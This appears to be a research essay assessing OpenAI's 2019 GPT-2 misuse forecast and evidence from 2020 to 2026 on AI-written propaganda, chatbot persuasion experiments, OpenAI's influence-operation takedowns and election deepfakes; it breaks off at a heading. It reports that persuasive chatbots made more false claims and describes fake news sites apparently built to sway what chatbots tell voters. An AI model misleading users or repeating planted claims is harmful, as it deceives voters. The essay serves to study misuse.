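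Press coverage was much blunter than OpenAI's announcement. The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, an essay against the decision, described a flurry of coverage about AI research becoming "too dangerous to release". The announcement does not contain that phrase, but The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, which compares the episode with Anthropic's decision to withhold a model in 2026, still says OpenAI declared GPT-2 "too dangerous to release".

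The journalists' claim that GPT-2 was too dangerous to release had some basis, since OpenAI did give "malicious applications" as its reason for withholding the model. If that claim were right, release should have caused serious harm, whereas hardly any outcome could count against the weaker claim that misuse was imaginable. A fair test needs a prediction between the two, such as that people would soon use GPT-2 itself, on a noticeable scale, for the four purposes OpenAI listed. OpenAI never put it that firmly, but a risk of roughly that kind would justify withholding the model.

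### Four releases in nine months

OpenAI had trained GPT-2 in four sizes, and it published them from the smallest to the largest.

| Date in 2019 | Model released | Share of full size | Released with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | 8% | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Samples of text from all four sizes |
| August | 774 million | 50% | A first report on social impacts and a template agreement for sharing models |
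| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 100% | An updated report and a program for detecting GPT-2's text |

(OpenAI first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

The February announcement had promised only a public discussion after six months. According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI moved to a "staged release" in May. It planned to watch how people used one model before deciding whether to release the next. For the May release, OpenAI considered how easily each model size produced coherent text, how soon others might copy it, and what misuse had appeared so far. It judged the 355-million-parameter model much less risky than the full one and thought many groups could already train something similar.

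Between August and November, other organisations released larger language models, so withholding GPT-2 no longer did much to limit access to comparable models. OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule anyway, to give the field a test case of a complete staged release. Synced (2019) reported the final release the same day.

### Replication by outsiders

Other developers caught up with GPT-2 within months. By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated it, although nobody had yet publicly released a copy of the full model. The chipmaker Nvidia had trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times as many as GPT-2.

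The people who could have published a copy of GPT-2 made different choices. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019), OpenAI's report on the process, describes two of these choices. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he would publish his replica, then changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen at Brown University published a similar model in August, partly to show that it could be done. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington built GROVER, which generates fake news for research on detecting it, and at first kept the largest versions private.

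OpenAI's caution persuaded some developers, but it took only two others to make it ineffective. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that, before the announcement, OpenAI did not know whether or how quickly other laboratories would build a comparable model.

### Would readers believe it?

OpenAI gave four universities early access to the larger models. The most useful results came from Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain, who tested whether readers found GPT-2's news stories credible. *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (Kreps, McCain and Brundage, 2020) reports all three experiments. The study was not fully independent, because OpenAI provided the model under a non-disclosure agreement and employed Miles Brundage.

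About 1,500 Americans, recruited online, took part in the experiment on foreign news. Each read either a New York Times article about the American seizure of a North Korean cargo ship or a GPT-2 story that began with the opening of that article. In an early group, 72% of those who read a GPT-2 story judged it credible, compared with 83% for the real article. In a comparison of model sizes, about 66% found stories from the 355-million-parameter model credible. The figure for the two larger models was around 75%, statistically similar to that for the real article.

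Those numbers make GPT-2 look more capable than it was, for two reasons. First, the researchers chose the stories by hand, keeping the best three or four out of every 20 in one round. This was a reasonable way to imitate a propagandist with time to spare, but a person still had to read and reject most of what the program wrote. One rejected story in the study's *Appendix* (2020) shifts from North Korea's leader to a recipe for a green Easter cake. Second, the appendix shows that the GPT-2 stories kept the sentences taken from the New York Times, so part of what readers found credible was the newspaper's own reporting.

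"Statistically similar" is also weaker than it sounds, because each version of the story had only 100 to 125 readers. With groups that small, if about 75% of readers believe each of two stories, the difference between them has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. The study could therefore have missed a fairly large advantage for the real article.

A later experiment dropped the human selection of stories. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each model, and the researchers used a simple program to remove advertisements and similar unwanted text. For each model, 200 people each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. The researchers combined these ratings into a score from 1 to 10.

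| Model | Average credibility |
|---|---|
| 355 million parameters | 6.07 |
| 774 million | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The gap between the two largest models was not statistically significant. OpenAI gave this as a reason for releasing the full model, since the 774-million-parameter version was already public. Some readers noticed problems, including one who complained that a story from the smallest of the three models described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. Others explained the errors away because the story seemed plausible, and nobody mentioned suspecting that a machine had written it.

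The remaining experiment came closest to measuring harm. In it, 1,506 people read a left-wing, centrist or right-wing version of a story about a caravan of migrants heading for the US border. Some versions came from real news outlets and some from GPT-2, with or without a disclaimer. People's politics affected how credible they found the story, but Kreps and colleagues found that reading it did little to change their views on policy. A campaign that repeated its message for months might have a larger effect than one article. The experiments support the claim that GPT-2 could produce believable text, but they do not show that the text would change people's policy views.

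### Propaganda for four ideologies

A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies tested whether extremists could adapt GPT-2. Its researchers made white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist and anarchist versions by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on a smaller collection of texts. They then had each version complete the sentence "The greatest danger facing the world today is".

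The four versions quickly picked up the vocabulary of their sources, and a program that sorts texts by topic could mostly tell their outputs apart, but the content was less reliable. The white supremacist version produced several lines attacking Christianity, apparently because one of its source texts, the manifesto of the Norwegian terrorist Anders Breivik, set out opponents' arguments to rebut them. The jihadist version produced a nonsensical sentence about wiping coloured edges from someone's teeth.

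This shows that a capable person could make GPT-2 imitate extremist writing, but not that extremists gained much from it. They already had plenty of propaganda, some of which the researchers needed to train the model. Any advantage would come from producing more text or varying it enough each time to escape filters, and the Middlebury researchers had not yet tested either against real readers or platforms.

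### How OpenAI looked for misuse

OpenAI looked for misuse mainly by monitoring websites and anonymous forums where people had previously spread disinformation or organised hate campaigns. It also consulted security experts and officials. It divided potential abusers into curious or ideological amateurs, people with enough programming skill to build a spam tool, and well-funded groups such as state agencies.

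Solaiman and colleagues found discussion of misuse on public forums but no direct misuse. The discussion followed the press coverage in February and had declined by mid-May. Most participants seemed to know little about machine learning, and only a handful announced explicit plans. Before the November release, OpenAI staff saw people talk about using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but found no code or instructions for doing so. The company said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

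OpenAI acknowledged in the report that this method could miss state agencies and sophisticated criminals, who do not usually plan on public forums, and that it could not devote significant resources to tracking them. It also knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models, but it did not report what the governments had used them for.

### Why "little misuse seen" does not mean "no danger"

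OpenAI looked for misuse by reading forums, which can reveal people's plans but not the text they eventually publish. The search would have missed someone who used GPT-2 to write fake product reviews without discussing it there. This was a realistic possibility, because other researchers had already fine-tuned the smallest public model to write convincing Yelp and Amazon reviews.

Nor could anyone reliably search the internet for the text itself. OpenAI's best detector correctly classified about 95% of samples in a test where half came from the full GPT-2 and half from people. On a real website, machine-written posts would be much rarer. Suppose that 100 posts in 100,000 come from GPT-2 and that the detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It would then catch 95 of the 100, but it would also wrongly flag

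0.05 × 99,900 = 4,995 human posts

so about 98% of its alarms would be false. OpenAI estimated in August that a usable detector would need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.99%. Even at 99.9%, half of the alarms in this example would be false. Short posts are also harder to classify than the long passages in the test, and fine-tuning made detection harder. When OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, the accuracy of an earlier, simpler detector fell to 76%.

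GROVER's detector missed most of the extremist text the Middlebury researchers had generated, but it almost never flagged human writing. The researchers therefore pointed out that if it flagged even 1% or 2% of the posts from one network of accounts, an investigator would have good reason to look closer. This partial solution works only if someone already suspects the network.

When OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse in November, the public had not yet had access to the full model, and the 774-million-parameter version had been out only since August. The finding therefore mostly concerned smaller models over a few months, and building a working spam operation can take longer than that.

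GPT-2's weaknesses also limit what can be learned from how little it was misused. Solaiman and colleagues noted that it was still difficult to get consistently convincing messages out of it without close human supervision, and abusers may have stayed away for that reason. The low level of misuse is reasonable evidence that amateurs were not about to flood the internet with GPT-2's text, but it is weak evidence about states and professional criminals, and almost none about better models.

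### Stunt, precedent or needless restriction

Some critics regarded the decision as a publicity stunt. It did attract publicity, and the announcement ended by inviting readers to apply for jobs, but this does not show that publicity was the motive. OpenAI had also put its doubts in writing, negotiated research agreements with four universities, and published findings that made its own model look less threatening. OpenAI could have worried about misuse and also enjoyed the attention, and these documents do not establish which mattered more.

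The objection about openness is easier to test. Without the full model, outsiders could not check OpenAI's claims about it or study its biases in detail. "Defending Against Neural Fake News", the paper that introduced GROVER, argued that releasing powerful generators helps defenders because a generator is the best detector of its own text. OpenAI's results partly contradicted this, since a detector built on RoBERTa, a model that does not generate text, did better than one built on a GPT-2 model of equal size. The samples OpenAI released in May also let anyone train a detector without the full model. The restriction was therefore milder than it first looked, and it lasted less than nine months. It most affected researchers who had neither a partnership with OpenAI nor the money to train their own copy.

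Some people defended the decision at the time. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* responded to the common comparison with Photoshop by arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make and that social media had never been so important as a source of truth. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), posted on the site of the teaching and research group fast.ai a day after the announcement, presented a case for release but reached no overall conclusion.

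According to The Decoder, Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staged release was not very useful for GPT-2, which others could easily replicate, but might set a precedent. It did so only in part. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that some researchers still recommended staged release, but that it fails if the model leaks. Stability AI tried something similar with its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, and the model leaked after 12 days. The Decoder concludes that the industry mostly chose to test models and add safeguards before release instead of withholding them.

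Partnerships like these have a weakness, because researchers who depend on a company for early access may hesitate to publish unfavorable findings about its model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford University, proposed that a neutral "staged release board" should decide who gets access, so that auditors need not fear losing it.

### Jack Clark's second thoughts

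Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director in 2019, helped write the announcement. In a 2024 essay in his newsletter *Import AI*, written after he had co-founded Anthropic, he reviewed what he and his colleagues had got wrong. He wrote that all the misuses listed in the announcement had happened, but mostly with much better systems that came out far later, and that they had so far been less significant than he expected. He added that the list had left out the most disruptive use, which was filling the web with low-grade text to make money.

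Clark attributed part of the mistake to OpenAI asking what an "evil OpenAI" would do with the model, meaning a group with similar skills and resources, when few such groups exist. Abuse became common only when companies put simple interfaces on powerful models, so that people with no technical skill could use them. He also regretted running too few experiments. Unlike the claim about fake news, the claim about impersonating people online was not backed by a study of readers.

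He also suspected that withholding the model had encouraged others to copy it, if only to prove OpenAI wrong. The Brown students fit that description reasonably well. GROVER fits it less well, since its developers wanted to study detection and were themselves cautious about releasing their model. No one can know whether fewer people would have copied GPT-2 if OpenAI had released it openly in 2019.

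Clark's argument about cost is stronger. He put the price of training GPT-2 at about $50,000 in 2019 and $250 in 2024, a 200-fold drop. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, put the price even lower, at around $20. At a steady rate, Clark's figures imply that the cost halved roughly every eight months, about as long as OpenAI's delay, so withholding a model of this kind can delay copying only briefly.

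Clark also concluded that policymakers should be wary of basing strict rules, such as licences for AI developers, on imagined harms. He was by then a senior figure at a company that such rules would apply to, which is a reason to treat this conclusion with more caution than his admissions of error. He still supported one recommendation from 2019, that governments should systematically measure what AI systems can do and how they affect society.

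### Verdict on GPT-2

The evidence does not support the forecast that people would soon misuse GPT-2 itself on a noticeable scale. The model's capability was limited, but it could write a short news story that most readers found credible when a person chose the best results. OpenAI found discussion of misuse and a few plans for it. No evidence from 2019 shows that harmful text from GPT-2 reached a large audience or changed an outcome. Clark, who had good reason to cite such a case, instead attributed most of the later misuse to better models. No one can yet test whether a government or a criminal group secretly used GPT-2.

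OpenAI's decision should be judged separately from the accuracy of its predictions, because a small chance of serious harm can justify a precaution with minor drawbacks. The delay's drawbacks were fairly minor, and it allowed time for some useful research on how readers respond to generated text and how to detect it. But OpenAI cannot credit the delay with preventing a disaster, since no visible disaster followed when it released the full model in November.

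## Propaganda and persuasion by language models since GPT-2, 2020 to 2026

OpenAI's 2019 forecast about GPT-2 was premature rather than wrong if propagandists began to mass-produce misleading articles and fake posts once later models wrote better and cost less. There is much more evidence about these later models than about GPT-2. Researchers have tested how well the models persuade people in experiments with tens of thousands of participants, and since 2024 OpenAI has regularly reported on propagandists it caught using its products.

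### Propaganda articles written by GPT-3

The GPT-2 experiments mostly measured whether readers found a story credible. *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) measured whether readers came to agree with what they read. The study used GPT-3, the much larger model that OpenAI introduced in 2020, and surveyed 8,221 American adults in December 2021.

The researchers started with six real articles that investigators had traced to covert campaigns, probably run by Iran or Russia. For each article, they gave GPT-3 one or two sentences containing the main point and three unrelated propaganda articles as style examples, and had it write three new versions. Each respondent read articles on two of the six topics and said how far they agreed with the main point of each. Their answers on the four topics they had not read about served as the comparison.

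| What people read | Share who agreed with the main point |
|---|---|
| Nothing on the topic | 24.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3's articles | 43.5% |
| GPT-3's articles, without the two (of 18) that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3's articles from a better-written prompt | 46.4% |
| The best of three GPT-3 articles from a better-written prompt | 52.7% |

With almost no human help, GPT-3 achieved 83% of the original propaganda's effect. The last row overstates GPT-3's persuasiveness. The researchers chose the best article on each topic by how many respondents agreed after reading it, then used the same answers to measure its effect, so some of the chosen articles probably scored well by chance. The comparison also favors GPT-3 because the human propagandists had only one attempt at each topic.

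Many of the claims were obscure, such as one that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the US–Mexico border. Few people hold firm opinions about that, so an article can sway them more easily than it can on immigration, where GPT-2's stories about a migrant caravan barely changed people's views. Respondents also answered in the same survey, shortly after reading. The researchers then told them that the articles were propaganda, which was ethical but made it impossible to measure how long the effect would have lasted.

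*Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* describes an experiment by Spitale and colleagues in which 697 people could not tell GPT-3's tweets from those of real users. Participants were slightly worse at recognising false tweets written by GPT-3 (scoring 0.89) than false tweets written by people (0.92).

### Conversations with chatbots

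Unlike an article, a chatbot can answer a reader's objections. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports an experiment in which 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them of a particular position on one of 707 political issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after.

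Conversations raised people's average agreement by 9.4 points compared with a control group, for example from 50 to about 59. This does not mean that 9% of people changed sides. The researchers then measured what made a model more persuasive.

| Change | Extra persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one of similar size | 3.5 |
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
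| Choosing each reply with a program trained to predict persuasion (open models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to provide facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Adapting the arguments to the individual | 0.4 |

Tailoring messages to each voter, which many people had feared AI would do, turned out to be the weakest method of persuasion. Using a program to choose among the model's replies matters more for misuse. The model drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and the program picked the one it predicted would change the person's mind most. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. A propagandist could run such a model without relying on a company that might notice the misuse and ban them.

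The most persuasive models made the most factual claims, and a larger share of those claims were wrong. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts, fact-checking software rated 62% of its claims accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But falsehood itself did not seem to help. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, one of the researchers, told Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to invent information, it became no more persuasive.

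Voters were harder to persuade about candidates than about issues, at least in the United States. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, assigned people to talk with a chatbot that supported one of the two leading candidates during the 2024 American election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. A fourth experiment covered a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelic drugs. In the American election experiment, which had more than 2,000 participants, about six minutes with a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, according to Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*. Lin and colleagues describe the effects as larger than those of typical video advertisements. The problem with accuracy appeared here too, and Vargiu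 and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, note that it was worse when the chatbots argued for right-wing positions.

In both studies, most of the effect faded. A month after talking with GPT-4o, Hackenburg's participants kept between 36% and 42% of their original shift in opinion. In the election experiments, roughly a third of the effect remained after more than a month.

These models are no longer the best available. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reported that AI persuades people better than human experts do in written conversation. The capability that OpenAI worried about in 2019 now clearly exists.

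### A Russian-linked website that adopted AI

DC Weekly was a website that posed as an American news outlet, with invented journalists. The BBC and Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub exposed it in December 2023 as part of a Russian influence operation. The website switched to AI on a known date, which allowed *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) to compare its articles from before and after the switch.

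Until 20 September 2023, DC Weekly copied articles word for word, mostly from the partisan American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. It then began using an OpenAI model to rewrite stories from Fox News and Russian state media. The operators carelessly published some of the notes the model had added to its articles. According to one note, the article followed instructions that favoured "Republicans and Trump while portraying Democrats and Biden in a negative light".

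After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busiest earlier period. Wack and colleagues used that period as the baseline because output had dropped in the two months before the switch, and comparing against those months would have exaggerated the increase. They acknowledge that the operation may have changed in other ways at the same time. The war in Israel and Gaza, which began 17 days after the switch, also gave every news site more to write about.

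The researchers also concluded that the site covered a wider range of topics, but their main measure does not quite show this. They estimated how much of each article dealt with each of 28 topics and calculated the article's entropy

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of topic i. Entropy is zero for an article about a single topic and rises as an article mixes more of them. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. But a site that published 28 articles, each on a different topic, would score zero, so the measure captures how mixed the individual articles were and not how varied the site was. The change in sources is better evidence. Before the switch, the operators relied on articles that already had the slant they wanted, whereas afterwards they could take a mainstream story and have the model add the slant.

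The rewritten articles seem to have worked about as well as the copied ones. In a survey experiment, 880 Americans read articles about the war in Ukraine from before or after the switch. Both kinds raised agreement with the article's main point. The older articles raised it slightly more, but the difference was not statistically significant. Ratings of the site's credibility differed by 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a margin of error of about 0.036 (calculated from the published p-value). A large loss of credibility is therefore unlikely.

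DC Weekly's best-known success was a false story that Volodymyr Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people repeated it on social media, including members of the US Congress. Wack and colleagues describe the operation's invented stories as "carefully crafted" and think the rewritten news served mainly to make the site look real. AI therefore probably helped the yacht story more by surrounding it with ordinary articles than by writing it.

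### OpenAI's threat reports, 2024 to 2026

In 2019 OpenAI looked for misuse of GPT-2 by reading public forums. Once people used its models through ChatGPT, the company could examine what suspicious accounts asked for. Its first detailed report on propaganda, *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (May 2024), found that its services had not significantly increased any operation's audience. Every operation had also used material that did not come from AI. Michigan Public (2024) quoted Ben Nimmo, an OpenAI investigator, as saying that propagandists still had to get their material in front of people "in a way that seems credible".

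Banning accounts did not necessarily end an operation. In August 2024 OpenAI banned an Iranian group, Storm-2035. OpenAI's *Operation “STORM-2035”* (2024) traced the group's output to five websites and more than a dozen fake personas on X. By June 2025 the group had returned and was writing comments about American, British, Irish and Venezuelan politics, according to OpenAI's *STORM-2035* (2025).

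Audiences stayed small in most of the cases that followed. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) reported that some posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) described Chinese accounts that invented American personas to join debates about AI and used ChatGPT to help automate the posting. OpenAI found no evidence that these posts had spread meaningfully beyond the accounts' own circles.

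The two operations in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, did better. The Iranian one, which OpenAI named "Bogus Bylines", offered editors opinion articles under the names of seven invented journalists. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that nearly 100 articles appeared in about a dozen mostly small and medium-sized outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. The operators used ChatGPT to polish the articles and prepare their pitches to editors. *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) reports that "Ervin B. Hoskins", for example, warned readers of a small Florida newspaper about the consequences of war with Iran and was also published in Daily Kos and Middle East Monitor.

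Printing an article by one of the fake journalists misled readers about its source, even if its contents were true. This is a different harm from reporting a made-up event. One of the outlets had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, although that does not show how many people read the articles. The same operators also generated social media comments in bulk, which attracted few views or replies. These comments were closer to the mass-produced posts OpenAI had imagined in 2019, and they did worse than the articles that human editors had accepted.

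The Russian operation, "Dark Clark", ran a fake research institute that claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. It employed local researchers who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. The operators used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of their false claims, aimed mainly at damaging Ukraine's reputation, spread far enough that fact-checkers and governments had to respond.

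But according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the group mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to a superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see it create campaign material. The operation that OpenAI rated highest for reach, among all those it has exposed, therefore seems to have relied heavily on people. OpenAI said both operations closely resembled those of "the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier.

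These reports cover only OpenAI's own products and only the operations it caught. A group using an open model on its own computers would not appear in them. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to find that its products gave propagandists little help, though it did report the two more successful operations.

### How investigators grade reach

OpenAI rates operations on the Breakout Scale, which Nimmo devised in 2020, before he joined the company. *The Breakout Scale* puts an operation in Category One if it stays within one community on one platform, and in Category Two if it reaches either several communities on one platform or one community on several. Higher categories involve wider spread and pickup by the mainstream media, and an operation reaches Category Six if it calls for violence or provokes a policy response.

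OpenAI put the Iranian operation in Category Four and the Russian one in Category Five. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* that these were the first operations the company had rated as high-impact. The published cases suggest that AI-assisted operations uncommonly reached real audiences, but no reliable figure exists for the share that did, because OpenAI publishes selected cases and nobody knows how many operations went undetected. Some reports also combine propaganda with other abuses, such as the scams and cyber threats among the ten cases in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025).

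A high category does not prove that an operation influenced anyone. The scale is practical because it lets analysts grade an operation without measuring whether anyone's behaviour changed, as Brookings explains. But a hoax that becomes widely known because fact-checkers debunked it may reach many people and convince few of them. The scale can also underrate an operation. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale works best for operations that try to go viral. A group trying to persuade only a dozen members of a parliamentary committee might succeed completely and remain in Category One.

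SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) argues that influence can only be assessed properly by comparing what people did with what they would have done otherwise. Nobody has published such a comparison for any of OpenAI's cases.

### From a paid survey to ordinary life

The experiments do have comparison groups, but they guarantee that people will see the message. This overstates what the same message would do outside a survey, because most people would never see it or would stop reading. A rough formula for the average effect on a population is

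average shift = share of people reached × immediate effect × share of the effect that lasts

Take the 3.9-point shift among likely Trump voters and assume that a third of it remains after a month. If 1 in 50 of those voters had such a conversation a month before the election, the average for the whole group would move by

0.02 × 3.9 × 0.33 ≈ 0.03 points

on a scale of 100. If half of them did, it would move by about 0.6 points. How many people a campaign reaches therefore matters far more than whether its chatbot is slightly better than another.

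The calculation probably still overestimates what a foreign propagandist could achieve. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants and doubted that people would otherwise choose to have long political conversations with an AI. In the election experiments, participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them, and according to Nature Asia (2025), the effects might not carry over to real politics. People who start such conversations voluntarily may already agree with the chatbot, and in a real campaign the other side would have chatbots too. However, a real campaign can repeat its message, which may increase its effect.

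### Is demand the limit?

Soon after ChatGPT made text generation widely available, Simon, Altay and Mercier argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023) that fears about AI and misinformation were overblown. Their main argument was that misinformation was already plentiful and easy to produce. Most people see very little of it, and a small group of strong partisans and people who distrust institutions consume most of it because they look for it. More supply makes a difference only if there is unmet demand, and people have limited attention.

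They also argued that few people would notice if misleading articles became more convincing, because most get their news from mainstream sources, and that AI could improve reliable journalism too. They estimated that the appeal of misinformation would have to grow 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news to tip the balance towards misinformation. For example, if 2% of the news people read is misleading and AI makes it 50% more appealing while reliable news stays the same, the misleading share would rise to 3/101, or about 3%.

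Later evidence largely supports their view about quantity. DC Weekly was already publishing plenty of copied articles before it used AI, and OpenAI repeatedly found operations whose mass-produced posts hardly anyone read. The small effect of personalisation that Hackenburg found also supports their doubts about tailored messages. But changing the overall balance between reliable and unreliable news is a demanding standard for harm, because a false story can do damage even while reliable news makes up 97% of what people read.

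Simon and colleagues are right that reaching people is the bottleneck. The best reply is that propagandists can place their material in outlets that already have an audience. Readers of that Florida newspaper came across Iranian propaganda without looking for it, in a paper they already read. AI can help with this too, by making a stranger's pitch to an editor fluent and professional. How much it helped is uncertain, since human propagandists have fooled editors before.

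Chatbots could similarly get around the limited demand for misinformation, because they could mislead people who come to them for information. Simon and colleagues mentioned in a footnote that chatbots might befriend people and then mislead them, but set the idea aside as speculative. *The next election influence campaign will target your AI chatbot* (Johnson, 2026) later described a different route, a network of fake local news sites in 14 American states that researchers think was built to influence what chatbots tell voters about candidates. Such sites could influence voters through chatbots even if no human ever visited them. There is evidence of the attempt, but not yet that it changed chatbots' answers or anyone's vote.

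More supply might also matter because people tend to believe a statement more after seeing it several times. Propagandists have long posted the same text from many accounts. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* considers what happens when AI rewords the text each time, so that the posts look like the independent opinions of many people. This rewording would increase the propaganda's effect on people who already see it, even without new demand. Propagandists would still need accounts with followers, which many of the operations OpenAI caught did not have.

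Simon and colleagues also acknowledged that most of their evidence came from rich democracies with competitive news media. That evidence may not apply well to Latin America, where Dark Clark worked.

### Verdict on each link

The capability to persuade arrived early. People had to discard most of GPT-2's output, but by December 2021, less than three years after OpenAI's warning, GPT-3 could write articles nearly as persuasive as real propaganda. By 2025, chatbots could move people's opinions by around 10 points in a single conversation, although more than half of that shift faded within a month.

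In September 2023, four and a half years after OpenAI warned about misuse of GPT-2, DC Weekly began using a language model to write misleading news articles, the first misuse on OpenAI's list. State-linked groups have since also used ChatGPT to create fake personas and write fake posts.

Later evidence partly supports the predictions about the reach of AI propaganda. Most of the operations that OpenAI exposed found small audiences. A few got into real news outlets or forced officials to respond, but they depended on editors, employees and carefully invented stories as well as on AI.

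**This prediction is not yet testable.** The experiments show that AI can change the opinions of people who agree to take part, but no study has measured whether a real AI-assisted campaign changed a population's opinions or votes. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (October 2026), DiResta described whether such campaigns influence public opinion as an open question.

OpenAI therefore anticipated what propagandists would do with language models. Nobody has measured how much damage this has done, if any, so it is unclear whether OpenAI also anticipated the damage or was wrong about it.

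## Deepfakes in elections, from the 2024 votes to the 2026 US midterms

A deepfake can show voters a candidate seeming to say or do something damaging, whereas machine-written propaganda has to persuade them with arguments or stories. In *Deep Fakes*, a paper circulated in 2018, the law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron argued that a fake recording could sway an election, especially if it was released early enough for voters to see it but too late for the candidate to disprove it. They also predicted what they called the liar's dividend: as people became more aware of deepfakes, dishonest politicians caught on real recordings would find it easier to call them fake.

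Neither forecast included a date or a probability. Rebecca Crootof's bet from the same summer had a deadline, and no known deepfake met its terms by the end of 2018.

The best-known institutional warning came in January 2024, at the start of a year of elections around the world. After surveying about 1,500 experts, the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk over the next two years, ahead of extreme weather and war. *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, written by the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute, quotes the Forum's warning that AI was amplifying "manipulated and distorted information that could destabilize societies". The two-year period runs until roughly early 2026. However, the ranking measures severity rather than probability, and it covers all false information,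 most of which has nothing to do with AI.

In a survey of campaign consultants described in FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*, 65% put deepfakes among their top three concerns about AI in politics. Only 15% said generating creative content had been a valuable use of AI.

### The Slovak recording of 2023

Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election of 30 September 2023, an audio recording spread on social media. In it, Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss with a journalist how to rig the vote, partly by buying votes from the Roma minority. Both said the recording was fake, and fact-checkers at the news agency AFP found signs of AI manipulation. Slovakia restricts campaigning in the last 48 hours before a vote, which made the recording harder to respond to. Šimečka's party won about 18% of the vote and lost to Robert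 Fico's Smer, which won about 23%.

This is very close to the case that Chesney and Citron had imagined, and some commentators called it the first election swung by a deepfake. But nobody measured how many people changed their vote after hearing the recording. Lluis de Nadal and Peter Jančárik disputed the commentators' claim in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* in 2024, pointing to conditions that had already made many Slovak voters receptive to pro-Russian disinformation.

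The size of the gap is another reason for doubt. If the recording made Progressive Slovakia's supporters stay at home or choose a minor party, the party would have had to lose about 5 of an original 23 percentage points, or more than one supporter in five, to lose first place because of it. If those who left all switched to Smer, about one in eight would have been enough, but few liberal voters were likely to make that switch. Either would be a very large effect for a single recording that its targets promptly denied. A smaller effect is quite possible, but no one can now measure it.

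### The New Hampshire robocall

In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, up to 25,000 voters received a phone call in which a voice like Joe Biden's urged them not to vote. The New Orleans street magician who made the audio said it took him 20 minutes and cost $1, according to *‘Not the AI election’* (Tuquero, 2024), a review of the year for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The calls did not change the winner, since Biden won comfortably as a write-in candidate, but they may have kept some people at home.

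Within three weeks, the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telephone services, banned AI-generated voices in robocalls. It later imposed a $6 million fine on Steve Kramer, the political consultant who had hired the magician. New Hampshire prosecutors also charged him with 13 felonies, but in June 2025 a jury acquitted him of all the charges that went to trial.

Kapoor and Narayanan point out that the call played a fixed recording, so a human impersonator could have made it about as easily. They also doubt that many people would believe the president was phoning them to ask them not to vote. The first point is right about this call, which needed one short script, although an impersonator would probably charge much more than a dollar. But the expensive part was reaching the voters, and voice cloning did not make that cheaper.

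### Seventy-eight cases from 2024

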